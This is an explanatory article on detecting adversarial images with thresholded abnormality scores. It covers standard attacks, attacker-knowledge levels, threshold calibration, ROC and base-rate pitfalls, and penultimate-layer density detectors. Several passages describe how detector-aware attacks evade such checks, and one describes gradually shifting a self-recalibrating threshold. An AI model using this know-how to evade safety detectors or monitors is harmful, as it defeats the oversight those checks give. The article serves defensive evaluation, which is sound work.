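# Detecting adversarial inputs by thresholding an abnormality score: signals, calibration and limits

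## Adversarial inputs and what a detector adds

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker uses the network itself to work out a pattern of pixel changes that most people would not notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture "truck" now labels it "frog". A detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input an abnormality score. The system rejects the input when the score reaches a threshold.

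Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace attacks on classifiers further back, to spam filters that senders evaded by adding characters to their emails. Speech recognition, malware detection and text processing have the same weakness, but researchers have developed and tested most detectors on images.

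### One image through a classifier

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, normally scaled to between 0 and 1. It passes them through a chain of functions called layers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe a basic layer, which multiplies the previous layer's vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of learned offsets and replaces every negative result with zero.

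The vector that comes out just before the last, linear layer is the penultimate-layer output, h. It typically holds several hundred numbers or more. The last layer computes z = Wh + b, which for CIFAR-10 is a list of ten raw class scores, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. For example, with three classes and logits of 4 for "truck", 2 for "car" and 1 for "frog", softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the prediction is "truck".

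Each of these last steps loses information. Adding 10 to all three logits does not change the probabilities. Since W maps hundreds of numbers to ten, many different vectors h produce the same logits. Two images can therefore receive the same label with the same confidence even though their penultimate-layer outputs are far apart, which is one reason detector designers examine those outputs.

### What counts as adversarial

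*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial input. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, an altered image x′ is adversarial when the classifier assigns it to a different class, its distance from x is at most ε (the perturbation budget), and it is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. A clean input is one that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier.

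The budget is meaningful only if the distance measure is stated. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, if a patch of four grey pixels has the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and an attacker changes them to 0.23, 0.47, 0.73 and 0.87, each value moves by 0.03. The L∞ distance is then 0.03 and the L2 distance is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. If the attacker instead moved one pixel by 0.06 and left the others alone, the L2 distance would still be 0.06, but the L∞ distance would double to 0.06. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the first change is within the budget and the second exceeds it.

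That figure of 8/255 recurs throughout the literature. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attack. The leaderboard's four tracks set budgets of 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, 4/255 in L∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10. Budgets in different distances are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

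None of these distances measures what a person would notice, as Carlini and Wagner conceded in 2016, and staying within the budget does not guarantee that the picture keeps its meaning. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small test in which people looked at attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the best model. The paper estimates from this test that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels, although the definition still counts them as adversarial.

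*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes suffice. If a score is a weighted total of n input values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε × m × n. With ε = 8/255, m = 0.05 and n = 3,072, the change is about 4.8, easily enough to erase a lead of 2 like the truck's. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If every weight has size 0.05, moving each value up or down by 8/255 at random typically changes the total by about 0.09. Deep networks are not weighted totals, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and its attack worked on the networks tested.

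The networks also assigned high confidence to their wrong answers. On MNIST (handwritten digits), one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The perturbation budget was large (0.25 in L∞, on images that are nearly black and white), but a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6% at a budget of 0.1. Rejecting low-confidence inputs would have let most of these images through.

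### The standard attacks

Attackers usually use the classifier's loss, most often the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For the truck above, this loss is about 0.17, and it grows as the probability of "truck" falls. Almost every evaluation includes the same four attacks.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, increases the loss in a single step by moving every value by ε in the direction that raises it: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).
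- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, maximises the same loss over many small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared L2 distance from the original image plus a weighted penalty, which falls until the logit of the attacker's chosen class exceeds all the others by a set margin.
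- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD that maximise different losses, an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation and a random search that needs no gradients, and counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds.

FGSM, designed for speed, uses the whole perturbation budget in one crude step. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the nearest image that the model misclassifies, and an attacker can raise the margin to get a more confident wrong answer in exchange for a larger change. The two attacks leave different traces, so a detector's success against FGSM is weak evidence that it will catch Carlini-Wagner.

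A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is robust. Croce and Hein describe how PGD can fail when a network's logits are so large that the probability of the correct class rounds to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. They ran their ensemble of attacks on more than 50 published models. For all but one or two, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

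The attacks on this list are still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner loss and AutoAttack at 8/255, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. But Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to test classifiers, and none of its objectives includes a detector's score. Running it on the classifier and passing the results to a detector therefore measures how well the detector handles attacks that don't try to evade it.

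### From classifying to rejecting

Much of the early work on adversarial inputs tried to make the classifier label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into the training data, a method now called adversarial training. This cut the error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against the one-step attack they had trained on. Defensive distillation trained a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed the attack named after them, which succeeded on 100% of images.

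Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training a firmer basis in 2017. They chose the network's weights to minimise the average worst-case loss an attacker could cause within the budget, and used PGD to approximate that worst case at each training step. Their CIFAR-10 network set a record for accuracy under attack, but it still classified only 46% of images correctly against their strongest one.

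By then, a number of groups had turned to the more modest aim of detecting adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner counted ten detection schemes in seven papers from roughly a single year, and attributed the shift to the difficulty of classifying such inputs correctly. Detection requires only a yes-or-no decision, not recovery of the true class, and designers can add a detector to an existing classifier. In a typical proposal, *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), the designer trains the classifier as usual, freezes its weights, generates an adversarial version of every training image, and then trains a small side network to distinguish the original images from the adversarial ones.

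Detectors were also attractive, and still are, because they leave the classifier's predictions unchanged, whereas adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 93.6% on clean images, about six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. The robust model reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, well above the earlier 46%. More computing power seems unlikely to eliminate the remaining errors under attack, at least according to the scaling laws in *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, which predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off around 90%.

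Detectors also reject some clean inputs. If a detector's false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it rejects, is 5%, then 500 of every 10,000 ordinary photographs get no answer. That is close to the six points lost with adversarial training, but the user can see that a photograph was rejected, and some of the rejected photographs would have been mislabelled anyway. Early detectors often had far higher false positive rates. Carlini and Wagner found that two of them needed a rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

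The system also needs a way to handle rejected inputs. A website can ask for another photograph, and a hospital can pass the scan to a radiologist. A car that rejects the camera image of a stop sign avoids a wrong label but still has not detected the sign, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system.

### What the attacker knows

Claims about a detector are hard to compare unless they state what the attacker knows. The literature calls attackers white-box if they have the classifier's weights, and black-box if they can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguished three levels of this knowledge, and most later work has kept them.

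A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, so the attack is called detector-unaware. To simulate it, the evaluator uses a strong attack to generate adversarial inputs against the classifier alone, then counts how many the detector rejects. Carlini and Wagner regarded this as the minimum test that a detector should pass to be worth considering.

A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detector's design, parameters and threshold τ. The attacker looks for an image x′ within distance ε of x that the classifier gets wrong and whose abnormality score s(x′) is below τ. In practice, the evaluator adds a term for the detector to the attack's objective and runs gradient descent on the sum. A poorly scaled term makes the search fail and the detector look strong. Detector-aware attacks of this kind defeated all ten schemes in the 2017 study.

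A limited-knowledge adversary knows what type of detector is in place and how it was trained, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, runs the perfect-knowledge attack against the substitute and submits the result to the real system. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool another trained for the same task. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by splitting the training data between attacker and defender. They added that the test is informative only for a detector that stops an attacker unaware of it but fails against a fully informed one. The test is unnecessary if the unaware attacker already succeeds, or if the fully informed attacker fails, since an attacker who knows less would fail too.

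The 2016 paper assumes that attackers have full knowledge of the classifier. It defends this assumption as conservative and realistic, since attackers can build a substitute from a system's answers alone. The limited-knowledge test applies the same reasoning to detectors.

### Four choices

The designer of a detector chooses the signal to measure, the rule that turns the signal into a single score, the threshold at which the detector starts rejecting inputs, and the data used to fit all this.

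Two schemes from 2017 differ in their signal, their score and the data they need. Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed kernel density estimation on the output of the penultimate layer. The score depends on how close that vector lies to those of training images with the same predicted label, and an input in a sparsely populated region counts as suspicious. The density estimate itself requires only clean images. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* uses a side network that takes its signal from an intermediate layer, and the score is the side network's estimate of the probability that the input is adversarial. Training the side network requires many adversarial inputs, which the designer has to generate with some particular attack.

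In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of the field, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) use training data as one of the main ways to classify detectors. They call a detector supervised if its designer trains it with adversarial inputs and unsupervised if its designer uses only clean data. Both kinds can use the same signal. For example, penultimate-layer outputs can feed a density estimate fitted to clean images or a small classifier trained on examples of attacks.

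## From score to verdict: setting the threshold and counting errors

A detector with threshold τ rejects an input x if its score s(x) ≥ τ and otherwise returns the classifier's answer. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) defines this rule for scores that use a network's internal layers. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

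A threshold applies only to the classifier and data it was set for. The detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) simplifies each image, for example by blurring it or reducing its colours, and runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified version. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 2. With the same target for false positives, the threshold was 0.0029 for handwritten digits and 1.1402 for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, because simplifying a photograph changes the classifier's probabilities far more than simplifying a digit does.

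### Calibrating on clean inputs

The usual way to set τ uses only clean inputs. The designer chooses an acceptable share α of clean inputs to reject, computes the scores of held-out clean inputs, and sets τ at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With α = 5%, about 95% of the held-out scores lie below the threshold.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector of adversarial images, gives an exact rule for setting the threshold τ. Sort the n clean scores from lowest to highest and set τ to the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up. For 1,000 images and α = 5%, k is 951. If a new clean input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector rejects the input only if its score lands above position k, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Here that is 50/1,001,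 just under 5%. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the detector rejects nothing, so a 5% target needs at least 19 clean inputs and a 1% target at least 99.

The proof requires the designer to fix the score before looking at the calibration inputs. Suppose the score measures how far an image's penultimate-layer output lies from those of the training images. A training image would then be its own nearest neighbour and get an unusually low score. A threshold set on training images would therefore be too low, and the detector would reject too many new images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, avoid this by reserving 15% of the training data for calibration alone.

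Ties between scores also cause problems. The proof covers a detector that rejects only scores strictly above τ, so if many clean inputs share one score, the detector must reject all of them or none. *ConformalGuard* (2026) reports this problem with a text classifier built on GPT-4o. At a 1% target, the calibrated threshold cut the classifier's detection rate from 88.7% to 56.4%. Breaking ties at random raised the rate to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the verdicts then depended on the random draw.

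### Tuning on a mix of clean and attacked inputs

The designer could instead collect clean and attacked inputs and choose the threshold that classifies the most correctly. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, did this with 6,000 clean images and 6,000 produced by Carlini-Wagner attacks, using half the images to choose the threshold and half to test it. On CIFAR-10 the detector was right 87.5% of the time. It caught 95.27% of the attacks but rejected 20.27% of the clean images. These errors arose partly because the classifier labelled only 78.3% of clean images correctly and gave unstable predictions on many of them.

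The rest comes from the objective. If a share π of the inputs are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, then

accuracy = π · D + (1 − π) · (1 − F)

When half the inputs are attacks (π = 0.5), one extra percentage point of detection offsets one extra point of false positives. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, each extra point of false positives must add 9,999 points of detection to be worthwhile, which is impossible because detection can rise by at most 100 points. On this traffic, a detector that never rejects anything would be 99.99% accurate, while the one tuned on the balanced mix would be about 80% accurate.

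The same researchers changed their method in *Feature Squeezing* for this reason. They wrote that because real traffic is mostly benign, an accurate detector with many false positives would be useless for many security tasks. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded it. On CIFAR-10, this detector rejected 4.93% of new clean images and caught 84.53% of successful attacks, although it also was paired with a better classifier and combined three kinds of simplification.

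Tuning the threshold on attacked inputs also assumes that the designer knows which attack to expect. The 84.53% is the overall rate for eleven attacks. The detector caught 98% or more of the images from every version of the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 20.8% of those from FGSM, a crude one-step method. A designer who had tuned the threshold only on Carlini-Wagner images would not have known that the detector missed most FGSM images.

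### What the best possible test would need

Let p₀(s) be the probability density of the score s on clean inputs and p₁(s) its density on attacked inputs. If both are known, the best rule is to reject an input when the likelihood ratio p₁(s)/p₀(s) exceeds a constant. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule based on s with the same false positive rate catches more attacks. A single threshold on s is equivalent to this test only if the ratio rises with s.

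The designer can estimate p₀ from clean inputs, but p₁ depends on the attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noted the same problem in computer intrusion detection, where choosing optimal thresholds would require knowing the distributions both when the system runs undisturbed and when it is under attack. With adversarial inputs, the attacker chooses p₁ and can change it after the detector is in place.

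Suppose, for example, that 5% of clean inputs get a low score, 90% a medium one and 5% a high one. One attack produces low, medium and high scores in 0%, 30% and 70% of cases. The likelihood ratio for a high score is 14, and rejecting high scores catches 70% of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate. A second attack produces low, medium and high scores in 60%, 38% and 2% of cases. The ratio is now 12 for a low score and 0.4 for a high one, so the best test rejects low scores. Rejecting high scores catches 2% of these attacks, while rejecting 5% of inputs at random would catch 5%. An attacker who includes the score in the attack's objective is trying to produce this second pattern.

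Detectors fitted only to clean data rely on an implicit assumption about p₁. For example, kernel density estimation on penultimate-layer outputs amounts to a likelihood-ratio test against an attack whose outputs are spread evenly over the whole space. There is no particular reason to expect a real attack's outputs to be distributed this way.

### ROC curves and the area under them

Each threshold gives a detector one false positive rate and one detection rate (the share of adversarial inputs it rejects). Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector accepts everything, to (1, 1), where it rejects everything. A detector that rejects inputs at random traces the diagonal. Axelsson adds that a curve should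 contain no dips, since choosing at random between the thresholds on either side of a dip would do better.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. It is convenient for comparing detectors because it requires no threshold and does not depend on how common attacks are. However, it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including those too high to be practical.

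Take two invented detectors.

- Detector A gives 60% of attacks a higher score than any clean input. It can't tell the other 40% from clean inputs at all.
- Detector B gives every attack a higher score than the lowest-scoring 60% of clean inputs, but it can't tell attacks from the remaining 40%.

A's curve jumps to 60% immediately and then rises in a straight line to the corner, so its area is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. B's curve rises in a straight line until it reaches 100% at a false positive rate of 40%, so its area is also 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8, even though the two detection rates differ at almost every false positive rate.

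| False positive rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

B would suit a system that can recheck 40% of its inputs, but A is far better for almost anything else. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends drawing ROC curves only up to a manageable false positive rate and computing a bounded AUC over that range. Up to a 5% false positive rate, A's average detection rate is 61%, compared with about 6% for B.

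Real detectors can behave like B. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network to check the first one's answers, then attacked the pair with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack designed to evade the check. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the detector caught 1.6% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. At a 5% false positive rate it caught 2.4%, which is worse than random rejection, even though its AUC was 71.5%. Under a detector-aware version of PGD, the AUC was only nine points higher, at 80.8%, but the detector caught 41.7% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

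Pooling attacks does not solve this problem. Görnhardt and colleagues combine all types and strengths of perturbation into one set and report a "global" AUC, because an operator must use one threshold without knowing what is coming. They are right about the operator, but an AUC computed against one set of clean images is just a weighted average of the AUCs for the separate attacks. One of their detectors has AUCs between 64.4% and 96.1% on five kinds of perturbation, and both the plain average of these and the global figure are 80.2%. The global figure therefore doesn't show how weak the detector is on some perturbations, and using a single threshold has no effect on it.

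Comparisons at a fixed false positive rate are more informative, and the resulting ranking can differ between datasets. *Feature Squeezing* lowered its false positive rates to match those of MagNet, a rival detector that uses a trained network to filter the image. At 0.40% on handwritten digits, MagNet caught 95.61% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 78.75%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 61.88% and MagNet 50.46%. With looser thresholds that gave false positive rates between 4% and 5%, feature squeezing had caught 98.15% on the digits and 84.53% on CIFAR-10.

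A detection rate also depends on which attacked inputs it includes. *Feature Squeezing* normally counts only those that fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, its detector flagged 22.22% of the failed attacks, so including them would have lowered the reported rate, even though the classifier had labeled those images correctly.

### When attacks are rare

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the detection rate, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is how common attacks are. Suppose 1,000,000 inputs include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 90% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. It raises 90 true alarms and, from the 999,900 clean inputs, 49,995 false ones. About 0.2% of the 50,085 alarms are real.

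The general formula is Bayes' theorem. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F)

with π, D and F as before. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and tightens the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

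At a 5% false positive rate, catching every attack would add ten true alarms, while halving the rate would remove about 25,000 false ones. The table makes the detector look better than it would be in practice, because a stricter threshold normally also catches fewer attacks.

Axelsson drew the same conclusion for intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten records. Even if the detector caught every affected record, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) said that the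 field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

Evaluations still tend to use test sets with a high share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, programs in which a language model operates tools such as email. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision (the share of alarms that were real) was only 7.6%. At the same threshold, a test set with equal numbers of attacks and clean sessions would have given a precision of about 80%. Precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

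The precision a system needs depends on the consequences of an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence against faked voices and video that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate contacts. If one contact in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the interventions are justified. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the defence must interfere with only 0.1% of legitimate contacts to keep that percentage about the same. More false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm triggers a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. The paper also recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic, and reporting precision for a range of base rates, because the true rate is rarely known.

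That advice also applies to image classifiers, because an operator seldom knows how many submitted photographs are adversarial, and an attacker can change that number at will. The operator can, however, measure the false positive rate using only clean inputs.

### How many clean inputs calibration takes

Calibration limits the false-alarm rate only on average. If many designers each drew their own calibration set and tested one new clean input, their detectors would reject no more than 5% of those inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), on the related problem of spotting inputs unlike the training data, objects that this average does not limit the false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set a designer draws. A designer who happens to draw unusually ordinary images will set the threshold too low, and the detector will reject more than 5% of clean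 inputs for as long as that threshold is in use.

If the threshold is the kth lowest of n clean calibration scores and there are no ties, the false positive rate varies across random calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. With 1,000 clean inputs and a 5% target, its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so a true rate anywhere between 3.6% and 6.4% would not be unusual. With 20 clean inputs, the threshold is the highest score, the standard deviation is about 4.5 points, and the true rate has a 12% chance of exceeding 10%.

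*Feature Squeezing* used around 500 clean images per dataset to set the threshold and about as many to check it. The measured false-positive rates were 3.98% on digits, 4.93% on CIFAR-10 and 8.33% on ImageNet. Chance differences between the two samples would typically shift a rate by about 1.5 points. The ImageNet rate is more than twice that far above the target, so chance is a possible but not very convincing explanation. The researchers also picked the combination of simplifications with the best detection results, which may have favoured one whose threshold was low by chance.

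A lower target false positive rate requires more calibration data. With n clean calibration inputs and a target rate of α, about nα inputs should score above the threshold, and the relative error of the false positive rate is roughly 1/√(nα). Keeping the error to a tenth of the target therefore takes about 100 inputs above the threshold, which means 2,000 clean inputs for a 5% target, 10,000 for 1%, and a million for the 0.01% rate in the table of alarms. *ConformalGuard* tested the effect of calibration size on a text classifier with a 1% target. With 100 legitimate examples, the average false positive rate was below the target, but the rate from a single calibration set could exceed it. The paper recommends at least 1,000 examples, which by the same formula still leaves an error of about a third of the target.

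A designer who wants a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use can aim for a lower false-positive rate. With 1,000 clean inputs, setting the threshold at the 962nd-lowest score instead of the 951st makes it about 95% certain that the true false-positive rate is at most 5%. The average rate across calibration sets falls to 3.9%, and the detector misses somewhat more attacks.

Calibration chooses a point on the ROC curve but does not change the curve. *ConformalGuard* states that someone who knew the test inputs' labels could have picked the same threshold by hand, and that calibration is useful because it finds one before deployment, using only legitimate inputs.

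### One threshold per predicted class

A single threshold can produce very different false positive rates for different classes. If clean images that the classifier labels "truck" nearly all get low scores and the scores of those it labels "cat" vary widely, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate overall might reject 1% of the trucks and 12% of the cats. Users who submit cat images would have too many of them wrongly rejected, and an adversarial image labelled "truck" could score well above most clean trucks without being detected.

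Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each class. They group the clean calibration images by the classifier's predicted label and take the 95th percentile of the scores in each group. The predicted label is the right one to use because the true label is unknown at test time, when the detector applies the threshold for the predicted class. The overall false positive rates were between 5.13% and 5.55% on three datasets.

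Class-specific thresholds also seem to have improved detection a little. With them, the detector caught 42.8% of successful detector-aware PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. The paper reports a detection rate of 38.8% at a fixed 5% false positive rate, presumably with one threshold for all classes. Some of the difference must come from the class-specific thresholds' higher false positive rate of 5.55%.

Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves fewer calibration images per threshold. Here, calibration uses 15% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is 7,500 in total or about 750 per class. At a 5% target, the standard error is about 0.25 percentage points for a single threshold based on all 7,500 images and 0.8 points for each of the ten class thresholds. For classes with fewer than 20 calibration images, the method uses the threshold for all classes together. A class with exactly 20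 gets its own threshold, with the error of about 4.5 points calculated above. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so reaching that minimum in every class would take 20,000 clean images, spread evenly.

### When the clean inputs change

The proof in *A Few Large Shifts* requires the calibration inputs and the new clean inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any sequence of scores. Images drawn at random from one collection satisfy this. A new camera, a change of season or a different group of users can break it even without an attacker, and a larger calibration set from the old source does not help.

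Small shifts in the scores can have large effects on the false positive rate because the threshold sits in the tail of the distribution. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve, and a new camera raises all of them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate now rejects 12.6% of clean inputs, and one set for 1% rejects 3.4%. If the scores rise by a full standard deviation, the rates become 26% and 9.2%. The relative increase is larger for the stricter threshold, which is a problem because rare attacks call for strict thresholds. Detectors for language models have missed their target false positive rates on realistic traffic in this way. A downward shift is easy to overlook because it lowers the false positive rate, but it leaves the threshold higher than necessary, so the detector misses attacks it could have caught.

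*A Few Large Shifts* concludes that new, representative calibration data is needed when the population changes. Recent traffic is the obvious source in a running system, but nobody has checked that those inputs are clean. If 2% of them are attacks with high scores, a threshold at their 95th percentile rejects only about 3% of the clean inputs instead of the intended 5%. An attacker who knows the system recalibrates itself could submit high-scoring images for a while, wait for the threshold to rise, and then send the intended attacks.

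## Scores from penultimate-layer outputs

Many detectors compute an abnormality score from the penultimate-layer output h, the vector that the last layer turns into logits. They record where the training images' vectors lie and give a new input a high score if its vector lies somewhere unusual. Depending on the detector, the score is based on how many training vectors lie nearby, how far h is from a class mean, which labels its nearest neighbours have, or how well h fits one class compared with another.

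### Why designers use this layer

The last layer is linear, so it can divide the classes only with flat boundaries. If a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, those boundaries must correctly separate nearly all of the images' penultimate-layer outputs. The outputs of earlier layers don't have to be separable by flat boundaries.

Long training also makes each class compact, an effect that researchers call neural collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, give a formal definition. If training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training images, the vectors of each class c shrink towards their mean μ_c. Measured from the average of all the vectors, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches

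−1/(C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. The network's prediction then becomes simply the class whose mean is nearest to h.

Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, note that in real networks the variation within a class shrinks but typically does not vanish, partly because the deepest layers cannot arbitrarily rearrange the vectors they receive. Each class therefore forms a cluster with some spread, and the space between clusters is emptier.

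A classifier with flat boundaries assigns every point to some class, including points in the empty space. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves h just across a boundary, where there may be few clean inputs. A detector can flag such a point by its distance from the clean inputs of its assigned class.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, stated a broader version of this idea, the off-manifold assumption. Natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. Earlier work had shown that moving an image along this surface can change what it depicts. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation that fools the network without changing what the image depicts must push the image off the surface. They expected deep layers to flatten the surface, making departures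 from it easier to measure.

This reasoning is incomplete because a change that preserves the true label need not leave the surface. Moving along the surface can also turn one truck into a slightly different truck. The detector also scores h rather than the image, and a network maps many images to nearly the same h, so an image that no camera would produce can still have an ordinary penultimate-layer output.

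### Kernel density under the predicted class

If the classifier predicts class t, and the n_t training images of that class have penultimate-layer outputs hᵢ, Feinman's density estimate is

K(x) = (1/n_t) Σᵢ exp(−‖h(x) − hᵢ‖² / σ²)

and the abnormality score is s(x) = −log K(x). A training vector very close to h(x) contributes almost 1 to the sum and a distant one almost 0. The paper's final formula uses the plain sum instead of the average. This makes no difference when all classes have the same number of training images, but otherwise it makes large classes look denser.

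The bandwidth σ determines how near a training vector must be to contribute meaningfully. Suppose the predicted class has three training vectors, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the new input. With σ = 1 they contribute 0.37, 0.02 and 0.0001, so the nearest one dominates. With σ = 0.2 even the nearest contributes only about 10⁻¹¹, and a clean input that falls between training vectors looks highly abnormal. With σ = 10 the contributions are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91, and the estimate is too smooth to reflect the shape of the group.

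Depending on σ, the kernel density score lies between a nearest-neighbour distance and a distance to the class mean. As σ shrinks, σ² · s(x) approaches the squared distance to the nearest training vector. As σ grows, it approaches the average squared distance to all the training vectors in the class, which equals the squared distance to the class mean plus a constant for the spread of the class.

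Feinman and colleagues chose the bandwidth σ that maximised the likelihood of the training data. The likelihood must be computed on vectors left out of the density estimate. Otherwise, each vector's zero distance from itself would favour an ever smaller σ. A larger training set allows a smaller σ because the gaps between vectors are smaller.

They first tried the score on a few handwritten digits attacked with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. With each step, the density fell under the true class and rose under the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the label changed. This fits the idea that an attacked image moves from one group towards another. It also suggests that an attacker could evade the detector by taking more steps, since the image may end up well inside the second group.

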